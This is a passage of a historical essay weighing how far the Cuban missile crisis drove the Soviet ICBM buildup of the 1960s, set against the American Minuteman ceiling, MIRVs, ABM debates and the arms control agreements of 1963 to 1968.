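In a 1972 study, Kahan and Long argued that the crisis had reinforced Soviet leaders' existing desire for parity by confirming their belief that nuclear strength brought political influence. Many people at the time thought the crisis had created that desire.

Kahan and Long argue that after the Cuban plan was defeated, with his bluff already exposed, Khrushchev had to conclude that there was no quick or cheap way to correct the strategic balance and that he would have to build long-range missiles openly on Soviet soil.

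This is a better argument than the story of a vow because it explains why Soviet leaders ordered the R-36 in the spring of 1962, before the crisis, and still had reason to order the UR-100 a year later, after it. It also doesn't depend on the testimony about humiliation.

Kahan and Long's argument is weakest in the step from the Soviets wanting parity more to their building more missiles. They describe what Khrushchev did after the crisis as a modest stimulation of the missile program, but they conclude that the setback in Cuba "ultimately led to" the massive buildup of the late 1960s. Their own account of 1963 and 1964 doesn't support that much stronger claim. They also lacked the decree dates that Russian missile histories later supplied, so a reader could easily mistake the R-36 and the new submarine for results of the crisis.

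More recent historians still link the crisis to the buildup. Burr and Rosenberg (2010), in *Nuclear competition in an era of stalemate, 1963–1975*, introduce their discussion of the Soviet ICBM force by saying that the Soviets were "determined never to be outmatched again in a crisis". But they also say that both superpowers built weapons out of fear, suspicion and a desire for diplomatic influence, and these motives all existed before October 1962.

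### The American buildup as a cause

The main alternative explanation for the buildup is the American lead itself. Halpern dated the turning point to 1961, when Soviet leaders saw that their deception had collapsed and had only made the Americans build faster. He thought they concluded that they needed a real intercontinental force. That year, he wrote, they stepped up construction of sites for newer ICBMs and began to harden some of the sites. He also thought the missiles sent to Cuba were meant to supplement the ICBM program and take some pressure off it, not replace it.

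This explains the orders of spring 1962, which came before the crisis. It also explains why Soviet leaders would keep building, since the American force kept growing afterward. When Brezhnev and Kosygin made their decision, the United States had about five times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, which would have been worrying even without the crisis.

The Soviet Union may have kept building after it caught up in ICBMs because the United States still had more bombers and, for most of the buildup, more missiles at sea. Former Soviet officials gave a similar explanation in interviews for a Pentagon study, which Burr and Savranskaya (2009) summarise in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They recalled wanting superiority, especially in ICBMs, because they believed that the United States was trying to keep its lead. Land-based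 missiles were also cheaper for them than submarines, which were awkward to deploy because of Soviet geography.

The American lead is hard to separate completely from the crisis as a cause of the buildup, since the crisis was the most vivid demonstration of what that lead could mean. Burr and Savranskaya write that Soviet leaders in the 1960s and 1970s had a "strategic inferiority complex". Cuba may have deepened it, but watching the United States install hundreds of missiles over several years would have done so too.

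### Technology and the weapons makers

Better missiles are the best explanation for the timing of the surge, which began as soon as the UR-100 was ready. Technology made the large program possible and affordable, but it doesn't explain why Soviet leaders went on to build nearly a thousand UR-100s when stopping at 300 would still have left them with a force that no American first strike could be sure of destroying.

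Pressure from the weapons industry is one possible cause of the buildup. Officials interviewed by the Pentagon's contractors described an "internal arms race" among design bureaus that built different missiles for the same missions. They said the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed services had requested, and that industry officials objected to proposed missile cuts on the grounds that workers would lose their jobs. If this is right, part of the Soviet force had little to do with the United States or the Cuban crisis.

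But the interviews cover 1965 to 1985, and much of what they describe happened in the 1970s, when Brezhnev was ill and Ustinov had become defence minister. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully convinced that industry had decided the size of the strategic forces. Many interviewees also held grudges, since officers blamed the factories for weapons they had not wanted.

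In 1963 and 1964 the industry was influential, but it did not always win. Khrushchev twice chose one missile and dropped its competitor. Brezhnev was less willing to refuse designers and officers. The crisis may have helped them by giving them a good argument, but they had been asking for large programs before it happened.

### China and Vietnam

China exploded its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev's fall. Gorton names the Chinese threat, along with American superiority, as a reason for the larger program of 1965. The timing is consistent with this, but the Chinese threat does not explain most of the weapons. Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers could reach targets in China, and China had no missile force that would have required a thousand ICBMs in reply. A Soviet government worried mainly about China would have put more money into shorter-range missiles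 and troops in the east.

China was probably more important as an audience. Its leaders had accused Khrushchev of both recklessness and cowardice over Cuba. His successors wanted to lead the world's Communist parties, so they had reason to look as strong as the Americans. To that extent, Chinese criticism was one way the crisis contributed to the buildup.

The argument that the Vietnam War caused the buildup relies almost entirely on timing. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam on 7 February 1965, while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi, and a sustained bombing campaign began the following month. Kahan and Long think Kosygin and Brezhnev approved the larger missile program at about this time. The bombing may well have made the United States look more dangerous and appeals for restraint less persuasive. But ICBMs were of no direct use in Vietnam, the missiles were already in development, and Kahan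 and Long do not mention the war in explaining the decision. The war may have made the program easier to approve, but there is no good evidence that it did more.

### The force of 1969 without the crisis

By the end of 1969, the Soviet Union and the United States were close to equality in ICBMs. If Khrushchev had never sent missiles to Cuba, the Soviet Union would still have had the R-36, the R-27 and the Project 667A submarine in some number by then, along with its older missiles. The crisis could have changed only whether and when the Soviet government ordered the UR-100, how fast it deployed its weapons, and how many it bought.

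By Norris and Cochran's figures, the Soviet Union had 1,053 ICBM launchers at the end of 1969. The 12 new submarines in service carried another 192 missiles, for a total of 1,245, excluding bombers and the older submarines with shorter-range missiles. The UR-100 accounted for 600 of these, or 48 per cent. Missilery.info lists about 860 UR-100s that year, which would raise the total to 1,505 and the UR-100's share to 57 per cent. If the crisis was the only reason for the UR-100, and the government would have built nothing else instead, the crisis was responsible for about half the force.

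The Soviet Union would very probably have ordered a light missile even without the crisis, since Minuteman was reason enough to want one. The order would probably have come at about the same time or somewhat later. To estimate the effect of a delay, we can assume that deployment would have followed the same course one or two years later.

| Effect of the crisis on the UR-100 | Extra launchers in 1969, using Norris and Cochran's count | Extra launchers in 1969, using Missilery.info's count |
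|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The order came one year sooner | 60 (5%) | 320 (21%) |
| The order came two years sooner | 220 (18%) | 480 (32%) |
| No order without the crisis, and no substitute | 600 (48%) | 860 (57%) |

The percentages are shares of the combined total of ICBMs and new submarine missiles. The second column is probably too low for a delay, because Norris and Cochran show unusually few new UR-100s in 1969. The third is also rough, because it combines a Russian figure for 1969 with their figures for 1967 and 1968.

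A single estimate requires a guess about how likely each case is. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that the crisis made no difference to the order, a 30 per cent chance that it brought the order forward by two years, and a 20 per cent chance that without it the Soviet Union would have built neither the missile nor a substitute. On Norris and Cochran's figures, the crisis then accounts for about 15 per cent of the 1969 force. If the chance of no missile is 40 per cent and the chance of no difference is only 30, the share rises to about 25 per cent. With other odds, anything from almost nothing to a third is defensible.

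These figures leave out any effect of the crisis on the number of R-36s and submarines. If the crisis caused the whole UR-100 program and half of the R-36s and submarines, its share would be 64 per cent. The figures also leave out Khrushchev's fall. If he would have stayed in office without the crisis and kept refusing mass deployment, the true share could be well above a third. But he had already ordered the missile, and American numbers would have kept rising whether he stayed or not.

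The answer also depends on what the crisis is compared with. If Kennedy had let the missiles stay in Cuba, the Soviet Union would have had a cheap substitute for some of its ICBMs and less need to hurry. The withdrawal gave Soviet leaders a stronger reason to build than they would have had if the missiles had stayed or if Khrushchev had never sent them.

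## Whether the buildup became an arms race with the United States

*The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) uses a definition of an arms race that the strategist Colin Gray proposed in 1971. The parties must see each other as adversaries, increase or improve their weapons rapidly, and plan their forces with general attention to what the others have done and may do next. Two countries that build weapons at the same time for unrelated reasons are therefore not in an arms race, and neither are two countries when only one is building.

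The last condition is easy to meet, since every defence ministry pays some attention to its rival. A stricter test is whether each side would have built less if the other had. If so, American programs should have changed when the United States learned of new Soviet missiles, and Soviet programs should have slowed some years after the American ones levelled off. New weapons should also counter the rival's forces, as extra warheads counter missile defences. Because weapons take years to develop, planners have to respond to forecasts, so each side can be reacting partly to weapons that the other never builds.

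### The ceiling on Minuteman

The American ICBM force grew fivefold between the end of 1962 and the end of 1967, as missiles from the buildup Kennedy began in 1961 arrived. It reached 1,054 launchers in 1967 and stayed there, with 1,000 for Minuteman missiles and 54 for the larger Titan II. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* (2013) is therefore wrong about the first few years after the Cuban crisis when it says that the Soviet Union built relentlessly while the United States stopped building and cut back. But the United States did cut its plans for further growth. By the magazine's account, it halved the Minuteman program, cancelled the B-70 bomber and set a limit on the number of ICBMs.

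McNamara judged American forces by a standard he called assured destruction, which required enough weapons to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a Soviet surprise attack. In a September 1967 speech in San Francisco, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, he said that 400 one-megaton weapons would kill more than a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. By this standard, a larger Soviet force mattered only if it could destroy American missiles before they were launched or stop them in flight.

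He also thought at first that the Soviet Union was not competing. In April 1965 he said that Soviet leaders had given up competing in numbers, but according to Kahan and Long, Brezhnev and Kosygin had approved mass deployment only weeks or months earlier.

By 1966 McNamara knew that the Soviet force was growing quickly. His plan for the forces of 1968 to 1972, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, forecast between 660 and 1,000 Soviet ICBMs in 1971. It still recommended keeping Minuteman at 1,000 missiles and cutting heavy bombers from 600 to 255 over five years. McNamara had considered ways to add missiles, including ten more submarines for $2.4 billion, a new ICBM that would cost $1.8 billion to develop, and missile ships built to look like merchant vessels. He advised Johnson not to commit to any of them yet. This is strong evidence against a race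 in launchers, because the American government saw its lead shrinking, had worked out what it would cost to restore it, and decided not to.

### Forecasts and outcomes

One possible explanation is that the government did not realise how far the Soviet buildup would go. The next table compares several American forecasts with Norris and Cochran's later counts. The 1963 forecast is from the March 1963 National Intelligence Estimate. The others are from a second McNamara memorandum, written in December 1966 about missile defence and also titled *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. The forecasts are for mid-year, so the last column gives the counts six months before and after.

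| Forecast made | What it covered | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1963 | All ICBMs, mid-1964 | 250–325 | 80 to 180 |
| November 1965 | UR-100s, mid-1968 | 200–250 | 380 to 540 |
| October 1966 | UR-100s, mid-1968 | 320–400 | 380 to 540 |
| November 1965 | All ICBMs, mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,053 to 1,361 |
| October 1966 | All ICBMs, mid-1971 | 800–1,100 | 1,361 to 1,511 |

The analysts at first forecast far too many missiles, and later far too few. They did well on the heavy R-36, forecasting 130 to 140 for mid-1968, when the true number was between 108 and 156. Their large error was on the UR-100.

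CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, a later official history, finds that the estimates of the 1960s were too low by about as many launchers as earlier ones had been too high, though the error was a much smaller share of a much larger force. It attributes the error to a failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or pass the United States. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a collection with comments by Garthoff, includes a 1976 CIA review that went further. The review concluded that Soviet leaders had apparently adopted ambitious goals and pursued them without much concern that the United States might speed up its own programs. The reviewers inferred this in retrospect from the forces the Soviet Union had built, and allowed that Moscow might have been uncertain for a time.

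The low forecasts probably made the ceiling easier to defend, but they don't fully explain it. McNamara pointed out to Johnson that Soviet deployment had exceeded the 1965 estimate but not the "higher than expected" case he had used to plan American forces. He was already preparing for a larger Soviet force than his analysts predicted, but he was doing so by improving American missiles rather than adding more.

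### More warheads on the same missiles

Between 1965 and 1967 the United States decided to put multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) on two new missiles. MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. Minuteman III would carry three warheads and go into existing silos. Poseidon would replace Polaris on 31 submarines.

McNamara justified these missiles mainly by pointing to Soviet defences. The Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, which American analysts expected to have 96 to 128 launchers. It was also building a second system, which the Americans called Tallinn, across its north-western approaches. Some analysts thought Tallinn was meant to shoot down bombers, and others thought it could stop missiles as well. McNamara told Johnson that the United States had to assume there would be some kind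 of ABM system around the major Soviet cities by the early 1970s. Adding warheads would directly counter such defences by giving them more targets to hit.

He also worried about a worse case, in which the Soviet Union combined a large ABM system with accurate MIRVs on the R-36. The R-36s could then destroy many Minutemen in their silos, and the ABM system could stop many of the rest. He called this unlikely, and at the time the Americans had no evidence of a Soviet MIRV program.

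The Americans were therefore responding to Soviet forces, but not to the number of Soviet ICBMs, and many of the defences they prepared for were never built. The CIA's 1976 review found that the estimates had exaggerated Soviet willingness to deploy ABMs beyond Moscow. The intelligence agencies had also predicted too few Soviet missiles, but their overestimate of Soviet defences encouraged the United States to build thousands of warheads.

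Soviet ABMs were probably not the only reason the United States installed MIRVs. It kept installing them after the 1972 treaty limited each side to two ABM sites. More warheads also let American planners cover more military targets, including Soviet missiles. McNamara's force plan projected that American deaths in a nuclear war would be lower in 1976 than in 1971, partly because American forces would become better at destroying Soviet weapons. Soviet planners would have had good reason to see that as a threat.

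### The Sentinel system

The other large American decision of these years was to deploy an ABM system, which McNamara announced in his San Francisco speech on 18 September 1967. The system, later named Sentinel, was to cost about $5 billion, and he said it was meant to stop a small Chinese attack. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) reports that American officials expected China to have 10 to 50 crude ICBMs by the mid-1970s. They thought these missiles could kill five to ten million Americans, and that Sentinel would reduce the number to less than a million.

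China was a real reason for the American ABM system, but not the only one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an ABM, and Congress had set aside about $168 million to prepare for producing one, the first such money since 1959. Gwertzman reported that the Soviet ABM had made Congress strongly concerned that the United States would fall behind, and that the administration had agreed to an American system only after spending almost a year trying to interest Moscow in talks. In August, Rostow (1967) reminded the president in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that the system could also protect Minuteman missiles to a significant degree from a Soviet attack.

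None of this shows that Sentinel was a response to the growing number of Soviet ICBMs. If anything, that growth was an argument against defending American cities, since more missiles would overwhelm the interceptors. The growth mattered more for Sentinel's successor, Safeguard. When President Nixon announced Safeguard in March 1969, he said it would protect American land-based missiles against a direct Soviet attack.

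### McNamara's theory of action and reaction

Gwertzman reported that nearly three-quarters of the San Francisco speech was about the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. McNamara also used the speech to explain why he would not build a larger ABM system aimed at the Soviet Union. His December 1966 memorandum gives the calculation behind that decision. He estimated that without an ABM system, a Soviet first strike in 1976 might kill 100 million Americans. The table shows his estimates for two possible systems, first with no Soviet response and then with the Soviet Union adding mobile ICBMs.

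| American ABM | Cost | American deaths, no Soviet response | Soviet response | American deaths after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cities, lighter defence | about $10 billion | 15 million | 200 missiles | 90 million |
| 50 cities, heavier defence | about $20 billion | 10 million | 650 missiles | 75 million |

The United States would have spent up to $20 billion, and probably much more, without becoming much safer. McNamara considered a Soviet response virtually certain because he thought the Soviet Union also wanted to be sure it could retaliate. In a comment that the State Department later published, Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, warned that Soviet leaders apparently felt "under the gun".

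In public, McNamara presented this as a general rule, saying in his speech that a buildup by either side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever their intentions. U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) quotes his term for this, the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". Time's *Defense the Missing Card* quotes his phrase about the "mad momentum" of new nuclear weapons.

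He had already made the argument to Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. According to Trachtenberg and colleagues, Kosygin answered that an anti-missile system might cost more than an offensive one, but that its purpose was to save lives.

McNamara's action-reaction theory is plausible for ABMs. He predicted that the Soviet Union would expand its offensive forces to overcome a large American ABM system, and American MIRVs support the theory because the United States used them to counter Soviet defences. His prediction about the Soviet Union remained untested, however, because the United States never built the large system. The theory also does not hold for all nuclear weapons, since McNamara recommended that the United States add no ICBMs while the Soviet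 Union was adding hundreds.

### The case against an arms race

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common story that American officials exaggerated the Soviet threat, built too much, and so forced the Soviet Union to keep up. He made his case in two articles in *Foreign Policy*, the second subtitled "Rivals but No 'Race'". According to Trachtenberg and colleagues, who build on his work, the evidence showed that the United States had tended to underestimate Soviet deployments. Wohlstetter added that neither overestimates nor underestimates necessarily led to a larger budget.

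The forecasts support him only from 1965 onwards. The earlier ones matter because the American expansion of 1961 followed several years of inflated estimates, though officials had begun to doubt them by then. The forecasts of Soviet ABMs were also too high. The common story is therefore wrong about Soviet missiles in the late 1960s, but it fits the start of the decade and the decision to build MIRVs fairly well.

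Spending figures are also evidence against a simple arms race. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, who estimated in 1969 that the Soviet Union was spending $16 billion to $18 billion a year on strategic forces and the United States $8 billion to $9 billion. If these figures are roughly right, the two budgets were not rising together. But outsiders had to guess at Soviet costs, and the Soviet Union was paying for the kinds of silos and submarines that the United States had mostly finished building. The same study's figure of a 38 per cent fall in American defence spending between 1968 and 1978 is less useful, because that period includes the end of the Vietnam War.

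Trachtenberg and colleagues, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, conclude that the Soviet Union did not reciprocate American restraint. They quote Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under President Reagan, told them that the ceiling on Minuteman missiles had helped fuel the Soviet buildup by giving Soviet planners a fixed number of silos to aim at. Trachtenberg and colleagues wrote the study to answer critics of present-day American nuclear modernisation, and many of the former officials they interviewed had spent their careers arguing for stronger forces.

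Perle's explanation could apply to the R-36, whose warhead was large enough to threaten a silo, although the Soviet government ordered that missile in 1962, before the ceiling. But Soviet leaders would not have built nearly a thousand UR-100s to destroy a thousand Minutemen. McNamara told Johnson that the UR-100 was too inaccurate and carried too small a payload to be much use against Minuteman silos, and was essentially a weapon for retaliating against cities.

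Brown's remark is harder to answer. The number of American ICBMs levelled off in 1967, and the Soviet Union added almost 850 of its own by the end of 1972. Some of these were already under construction when the American number levelled off, and a country that is behind has to keep building after its rival stops to catch up. But the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States by the end of 1970 at the latest, and it kept building after that.

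When the Soviet Union caught up depends on which weapons are counted. At the end of 1970 it had 1,665 missiles on land and on its new Yankee submarines, while the United States had 1,710 on land and at sea. A year later the Soviet total was 1,991. By this measure the Soviet Union passed the United States in 1971, later and by a smaller margin than the ICBM figures suggest. The United States still had many more heavy bombers.

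### What the ceiling left out

American restraint also looks smaller if we count warheads. McNamara's December 1966 memorandum projected both sides' forces for mid-1976, assuming that the Soviet Union did not respond to an American ABM system. The United States would have 1,683 land- and sea-based missiles and the Soviet Union between about 1,080 and 1,600, an American lead of at most about one and a half to one. But the American missiles would carry 6,931 warheads, against 1,083 to 1,608 on the Soviet side, a lead of at least four to one.

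McNamara was also replacing older missiles with more accurate ones. Pentagon officials quoted in *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, a press report, said each new missile would be worth considerably more than the one it replaced. Trachtenberg and colleagues correctly reply that the total American stockpile and its explosive power both fell after the 1960s. But the stockpile included thousands of short-range weapons that could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States, and a small accurate warhead can threaten a silo better than a large inaccurate one. To Moscow, a force that was adding thousands of accurate warheads would have looked like it was still growing.

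Two other studies that Trachtenberg and colleagues cite come closer to the truth than either McNamara's law or Brown's remark. The contractors who interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon thought that the defence industry had mostly driven the size of the buildup, but they also concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology. A Pentagon history finished in 1981 found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected the idea that either side had armed only in direct reaction to the other.

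Until about 1967 the Soviet Union was mostly catching up, while the United States finished a program it had begun in 1961. After that the two countries raced in different measures, the Soviet Union in launchers and the United States in warheads and accuracy. This meets Gray's definition of an arms race but only partly passes the stricter test. The United States would probably have built fewer MIRVs without Soviet work on an ABM system, and the Soviet Union would probably have built fewer UR-100s if the United States had stopped at a few hundred Minutemen.

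Brezhnev and Kosygin had only about 180 ICBMs in early 1965. An American promise to stop at 1,000 ICBMs would have meant permanent inferiority for them, so it's not surprising that they didn't reciprocate.

The Cuban crisis had little to do with the American side of the arms race. McNamara said MIRVs were a response to Soviet ABMs and Sentinel was a defense against Chinese missiles. If the crisis contributed to the race, it did so mainly by increasing the number of missiles the Soviet Union built, which the United States chose not to match.

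## Whether the crisis produced more racing than restraint

After October 1962, Soviet and American leaders could show restraint by avoiding direct confrontations, by making it easier to talk in an emergency, or by forgoing weapons. They could do any of these without the others, and for most of the next ten years the two governments talked more and threatened each other less while building many more missiles.

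Kahan and Long thought the change in conduct was more significant than the arms control agreements. Khrushchev gave the Western powers ultimatums over Berlin in 1958 and 1961, but none after Cuba. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that the time for confrontation was over.

Soviet leaders did not grow much bolder as their forces grew, which suggests that weakness was not the only reason for their caution. They took a risk at Cienfuegos in 1970 but backed off. They had often made threats over Berlin, but now they negotiated, and in 1971, when they had more ICBMs than the United States, they signed an agreement on the city with the Western powers. The missile crisis doesn't fully explain this change, because the Berlin Wall, which East Germany put up in 1961, had already made the city a less urgent problem for Moscow.

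### What the agreements of 1963 to 1968 limited

Restraint in armament is much harder to find. The table lists the main agreements of these years, some of which were only parallel statements.

| Agreement | What it limited | Missiles it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hot line, June 1963 | Nothing; it linked the two capitals directly | None |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | None |
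| UN resolution on weapons in orbit, October 1963 | Nuclear weapons stationed in space | None |
| Parallel cuts in fissile material, April 1964 | Production of plutonium and enriched uranium | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | None |

The test ban is the agreement that people most often credit to the crisis, and Khrushchev and Kennedy did discuss it in letters that December. But the two governments had been negotiating about tests since the Eisenhower administration, and Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, notes that they concluded the treaty only after the Soviet Union had caught up in atmospheric testing. Both countries could still test warheads underground. According to Cameron, McNamara told the Senate that the treaty might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground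 tests. A complete ban would have meaningfully constrained new warheads, but it stalled over inspections. According to the official history by ACDA, the American arms control agency, Moscow withdrew Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections after the signing and maintained that none were needed.

Cameron thinks the test ban treaty's main purpose was political. It made it harder for signatories without a nuclear bomb to develop one, and the country that most worried Moscow was West Germany. American and Soviet officials reached an unspoken understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. On this view the treaty was a real success, but more as a change in how the superpowers dealt with each other than as a limit on their weapons.

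The Soviet Union gave up little under the resolution on weapons in orbit. In 1964 the CIA analyst Halpern cited bombardment satellites as a field that Soviet leaders would gladly rule out, because they were weak in it or had no particular reason to compete. The resolution nearly covered one missile in the buildup, a version of the R-36 that could put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it had circled the earth. The Soviet Union deployed it, and American officials accepted that a weapon that never completed an orbit did not violate the resolution.

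Plutonium and enriched uranium are the explosive materials in nuclear weapons, so cutting their production could in principle have limited the number of warheads. On 20 April 1964 Johnson announced that, counting earlier reductions, American output of plutonium would fall by 20 per cent and of enriched uranium by 40 per cent, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev said he would stop building two large plutonium reactors, but he gave no figure for uranium and said the Soviet government would decide the amount. He acknowledged, "This is not a disarmament measure." Neither side had to allow inspections. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010) recounts that American presidents from Eisenhower onwards sought a treaty to end production altogether but never got one.

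The Non-Proliferation Treaty was the most ambitious of the five, but it required almost no change in the superpowers' own forces. They had to pursue disarmament measures but did not have to conclude any. The main obstacle to the treaty had been an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed NATO ships with multinational crews, which Moscow feared would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the two governments settled this between 1964 and 1966 by keeping the existing arrangements in Europe and denying West Germany weapons of its own. China's first nuclear test and the prospect that India would follow did more than the Cuban crisis to bring them together. The treaty should not count as a result of the crisis merely because it came later, if the R-36 is excluded because Soviet leaders ordered it earlier.

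### Two effects of the same fright

The simplest explanation is that these agreements and the buildup were separate reactions to the crisis. It frightened both governments and also reminded Soviet leaders how weak they were. They could respond to both concerns at once, since setting up a hot line did not require giving up any missiles. Kokoshin, the Russian security official, similarly writes that the crisis sobered both leaderships and taught them to avoid nuclear standoffs, but also led both to strengthen their intercontinental forces.

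Khrushchev's own record fits this well. In March 1963 he chaired the Presidium meeting that ordered the UR-100, and in August his government signed the test ban. He saw the two decisions as compatible, and they were, since a leader who fears war can want both fewer confrontations and a force strong enough to deter an attack.

The agreements reached before 1972 did not limit missiles, even though leaders had feared missiles during the crisis and should have wanted to limit them too. Either their fear was too weak to overcome military interests, or one side had a reason to keep missiles out of the negotiations.

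### Détente as time and cover

One such reason is that the Soviet Union needed time to catch up. Kahan and Long thought Khrushchev used friendlier relations partly to gain that time, though he also sincerely wanted to reduce the risk of war. Halpern wrote in 1964 that Soviet leaders hoped arms control would at least keep the gap from widening and might at best tip the balance in their favour.

The idea that diplomacy was a cover for the buildup fits Brezhnev and Kosygin better than it fits Khrushchev as these accounts describe him. Khrushchev had just cut the published military budget, and in Halpern's version he was using diplomacy in place of missiles he did not want to pay for. Brezhnev and Kosygin approved mass deployment, probably in early 1965, and negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the silos were under construction.

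Sonnenfeldt took the idea much further in a memorandum he sent Kissinger in October 1970, as the Cienfuegos affair was ending. He suggested that whoever had persuaded Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, or had supported him in it, had expected the plan to fail. They expected the United States to discover the missiles, force a confrontation, and use its geographic and strategic advantages to make the Soviet Union back down. Khrushchev would then be unable to keep refusing the armed forces the money they wanted. Sonnenfeldt cited Kuznetsov's remark as support.

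Détente then protected the buildup. Sonnenfeldt's list of détente measures included the hot line, the test ban, the cuts in fissile material, which he called abortive, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Soviet overtures to Western Europe. He thought they were good insurance against American attempts to follow the victory in Cuba with more pressure. They also helped persuade McNamara that American programs needed no increase, and they might induce Western countries to help finance the buildup through trade. He left open whether anyone had planned to combine détente with the buildup or the combination had come out of a political bargain in Moscow.

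Sonnenfeldt suspected that the same thing had happened in 1970, and that a group resembling a Soviet military-industrial complex might have provoked Washington at Cienfuegos to win more money in the next five-year plan. He therefore told Kissinger to expect large new Soviet military spending together with "an invigorated détente policy, including summitry". Moscow might well accept an arms agreement that limited launchers, the R-36 and ABMs, because it would still be free to develop MIRVs and make its missiles more accurate. Sonnenfeldt thought the United States would face hard defense decisions even, or especially, if the talks succeeded, whereas Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, had been giving the impression that it would face them only if the talks failed.

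This was a very good forecast. Nixon went to Moscow in May 1972 and signed an agreement much like the one Sonnenfeldt described. But anyone who had noticed that the Soviet Union wanted both parity and better relations could have made the same forecast without the plot.

The evidence for the plot is poor. Sonnenfeldt called it unprovable, and a month earlier he had sent Kissinger a nearly opposite theory, in which Soviet leaders thought Washington already knew about the missiles and would keep quiet during an election year, and were astonished by the American reaction. Shevchenko contradicts the plot directly in the extract that Time published, saying that Khrushchev imposed the Cuban venture on the military. The head of the Foreign Ministry's Latin American department told Shevchenko that there was no plan for what to do if the operation failed. Shevchenko was not present at the decision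 either, but his version assumes much less cunning. If the generals did set a trap for Khrushchev, it did not bring them mass deployment while he was in power, since he kept refusing it until he fell two years later.

Even if there was no plot, détente plausibly made the buildup easier. American officials misread Soviet intentions in the mid-1960s. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser, concluded from the agreements of 1963 that Khrushchev had decided to "forgo trying to win the arms race", as Rodman notes in Commentary. It is harder to show that the United States would have built more without détente, because McNamara kept the ceiling on Minuteman even after he knew that the Soviet force was growing quickly.

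### Parity as the condition for limits

Soviet leaders might have had a less devious reason for keeping missiles out of negotiations. A limit on numbers usually preserves the existing ratio, and until the late 1960s that ratio heavily favored the United States. Kahan and Long say that the Soviet Union refused to negotiate until it had reached parity, including in the visible number of missiles. If they are right, the buildup set back arms control but also eventually made limits on missiles acceptable to Moscow.

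The clearest test came in January 1964, when Johnson proposed to the disarmament committee in Geneva that the two sides explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their strategic missiles, bombers and defences. By Norris and Cochran's count, the Soviet Union then had about 80 ICBM launchers and the United States about 600. Maurer points out that any freeze agreed while the United States was ahead would have preserved its lead indefinitely, and that Soviet leaders would not sign one after their humiliation in Cuba.

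The Soviets had a rival proposal, the "nuclear umbrella", under which each superpower would keep a limited number of missiles until the world had completed general disarmament. Later in 1964, a Czechoslovak delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that its work on general disarmament that year had centred almost entirely on missiles and other delivery vehicles, particularly this proposal. The umbrella would have required far deeper cuts from the Americans, so each side had proposed the limit that would restrict it least. The Soviet government also regularly objected to foreign inspectors, so numbers alone may not explain its refusal.

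The Glassboro summit of June 1967 is a harder case, because Kosygin gave several reasons for not starting talks and inferiority was not one of them. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* compiles what the two sides said there about missiles. Johnson complained that the Soviet government had agreed three months earlier to discuss ABMs and had then done nothing. Kosygin replied that the trouble came from offensive weapons, and that he would agree to consider the whole arms race, offence and defence together. McNamara answered that he was proposing exactly that. Johnson repeated the proposal that afternoon, and Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

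They met again two days later. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin told Johnson over lunch that talk of smaller military budgets was academic while the United States was spending more than $20 billion on Vietnam. He objected again that the American proposals covered only defences, and Johnson corrected him again. Kosygin then offered to come back with a delegation of experts, but said he saw no real possibilities while Vietnam and the Middle East remained unsettled. Johnson twice asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but did not get a date.

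Cuba came up at the same lunch. Kosygin remarked that the United States had gone to war, in Vietnam, while the Soviet Union had not. Johnson replied that the United States had not gone to war over Cuba, although the Soviet Union had put missiles there. Kosygin said that the Soviet Union had not gone to war either and had withdrawn the missiles. He was trying to win an argument, so this is weak evidence of what he felt. Still, he presented the withdrawal as sensible and did not cite Cuba as a reason his country was building missiles.

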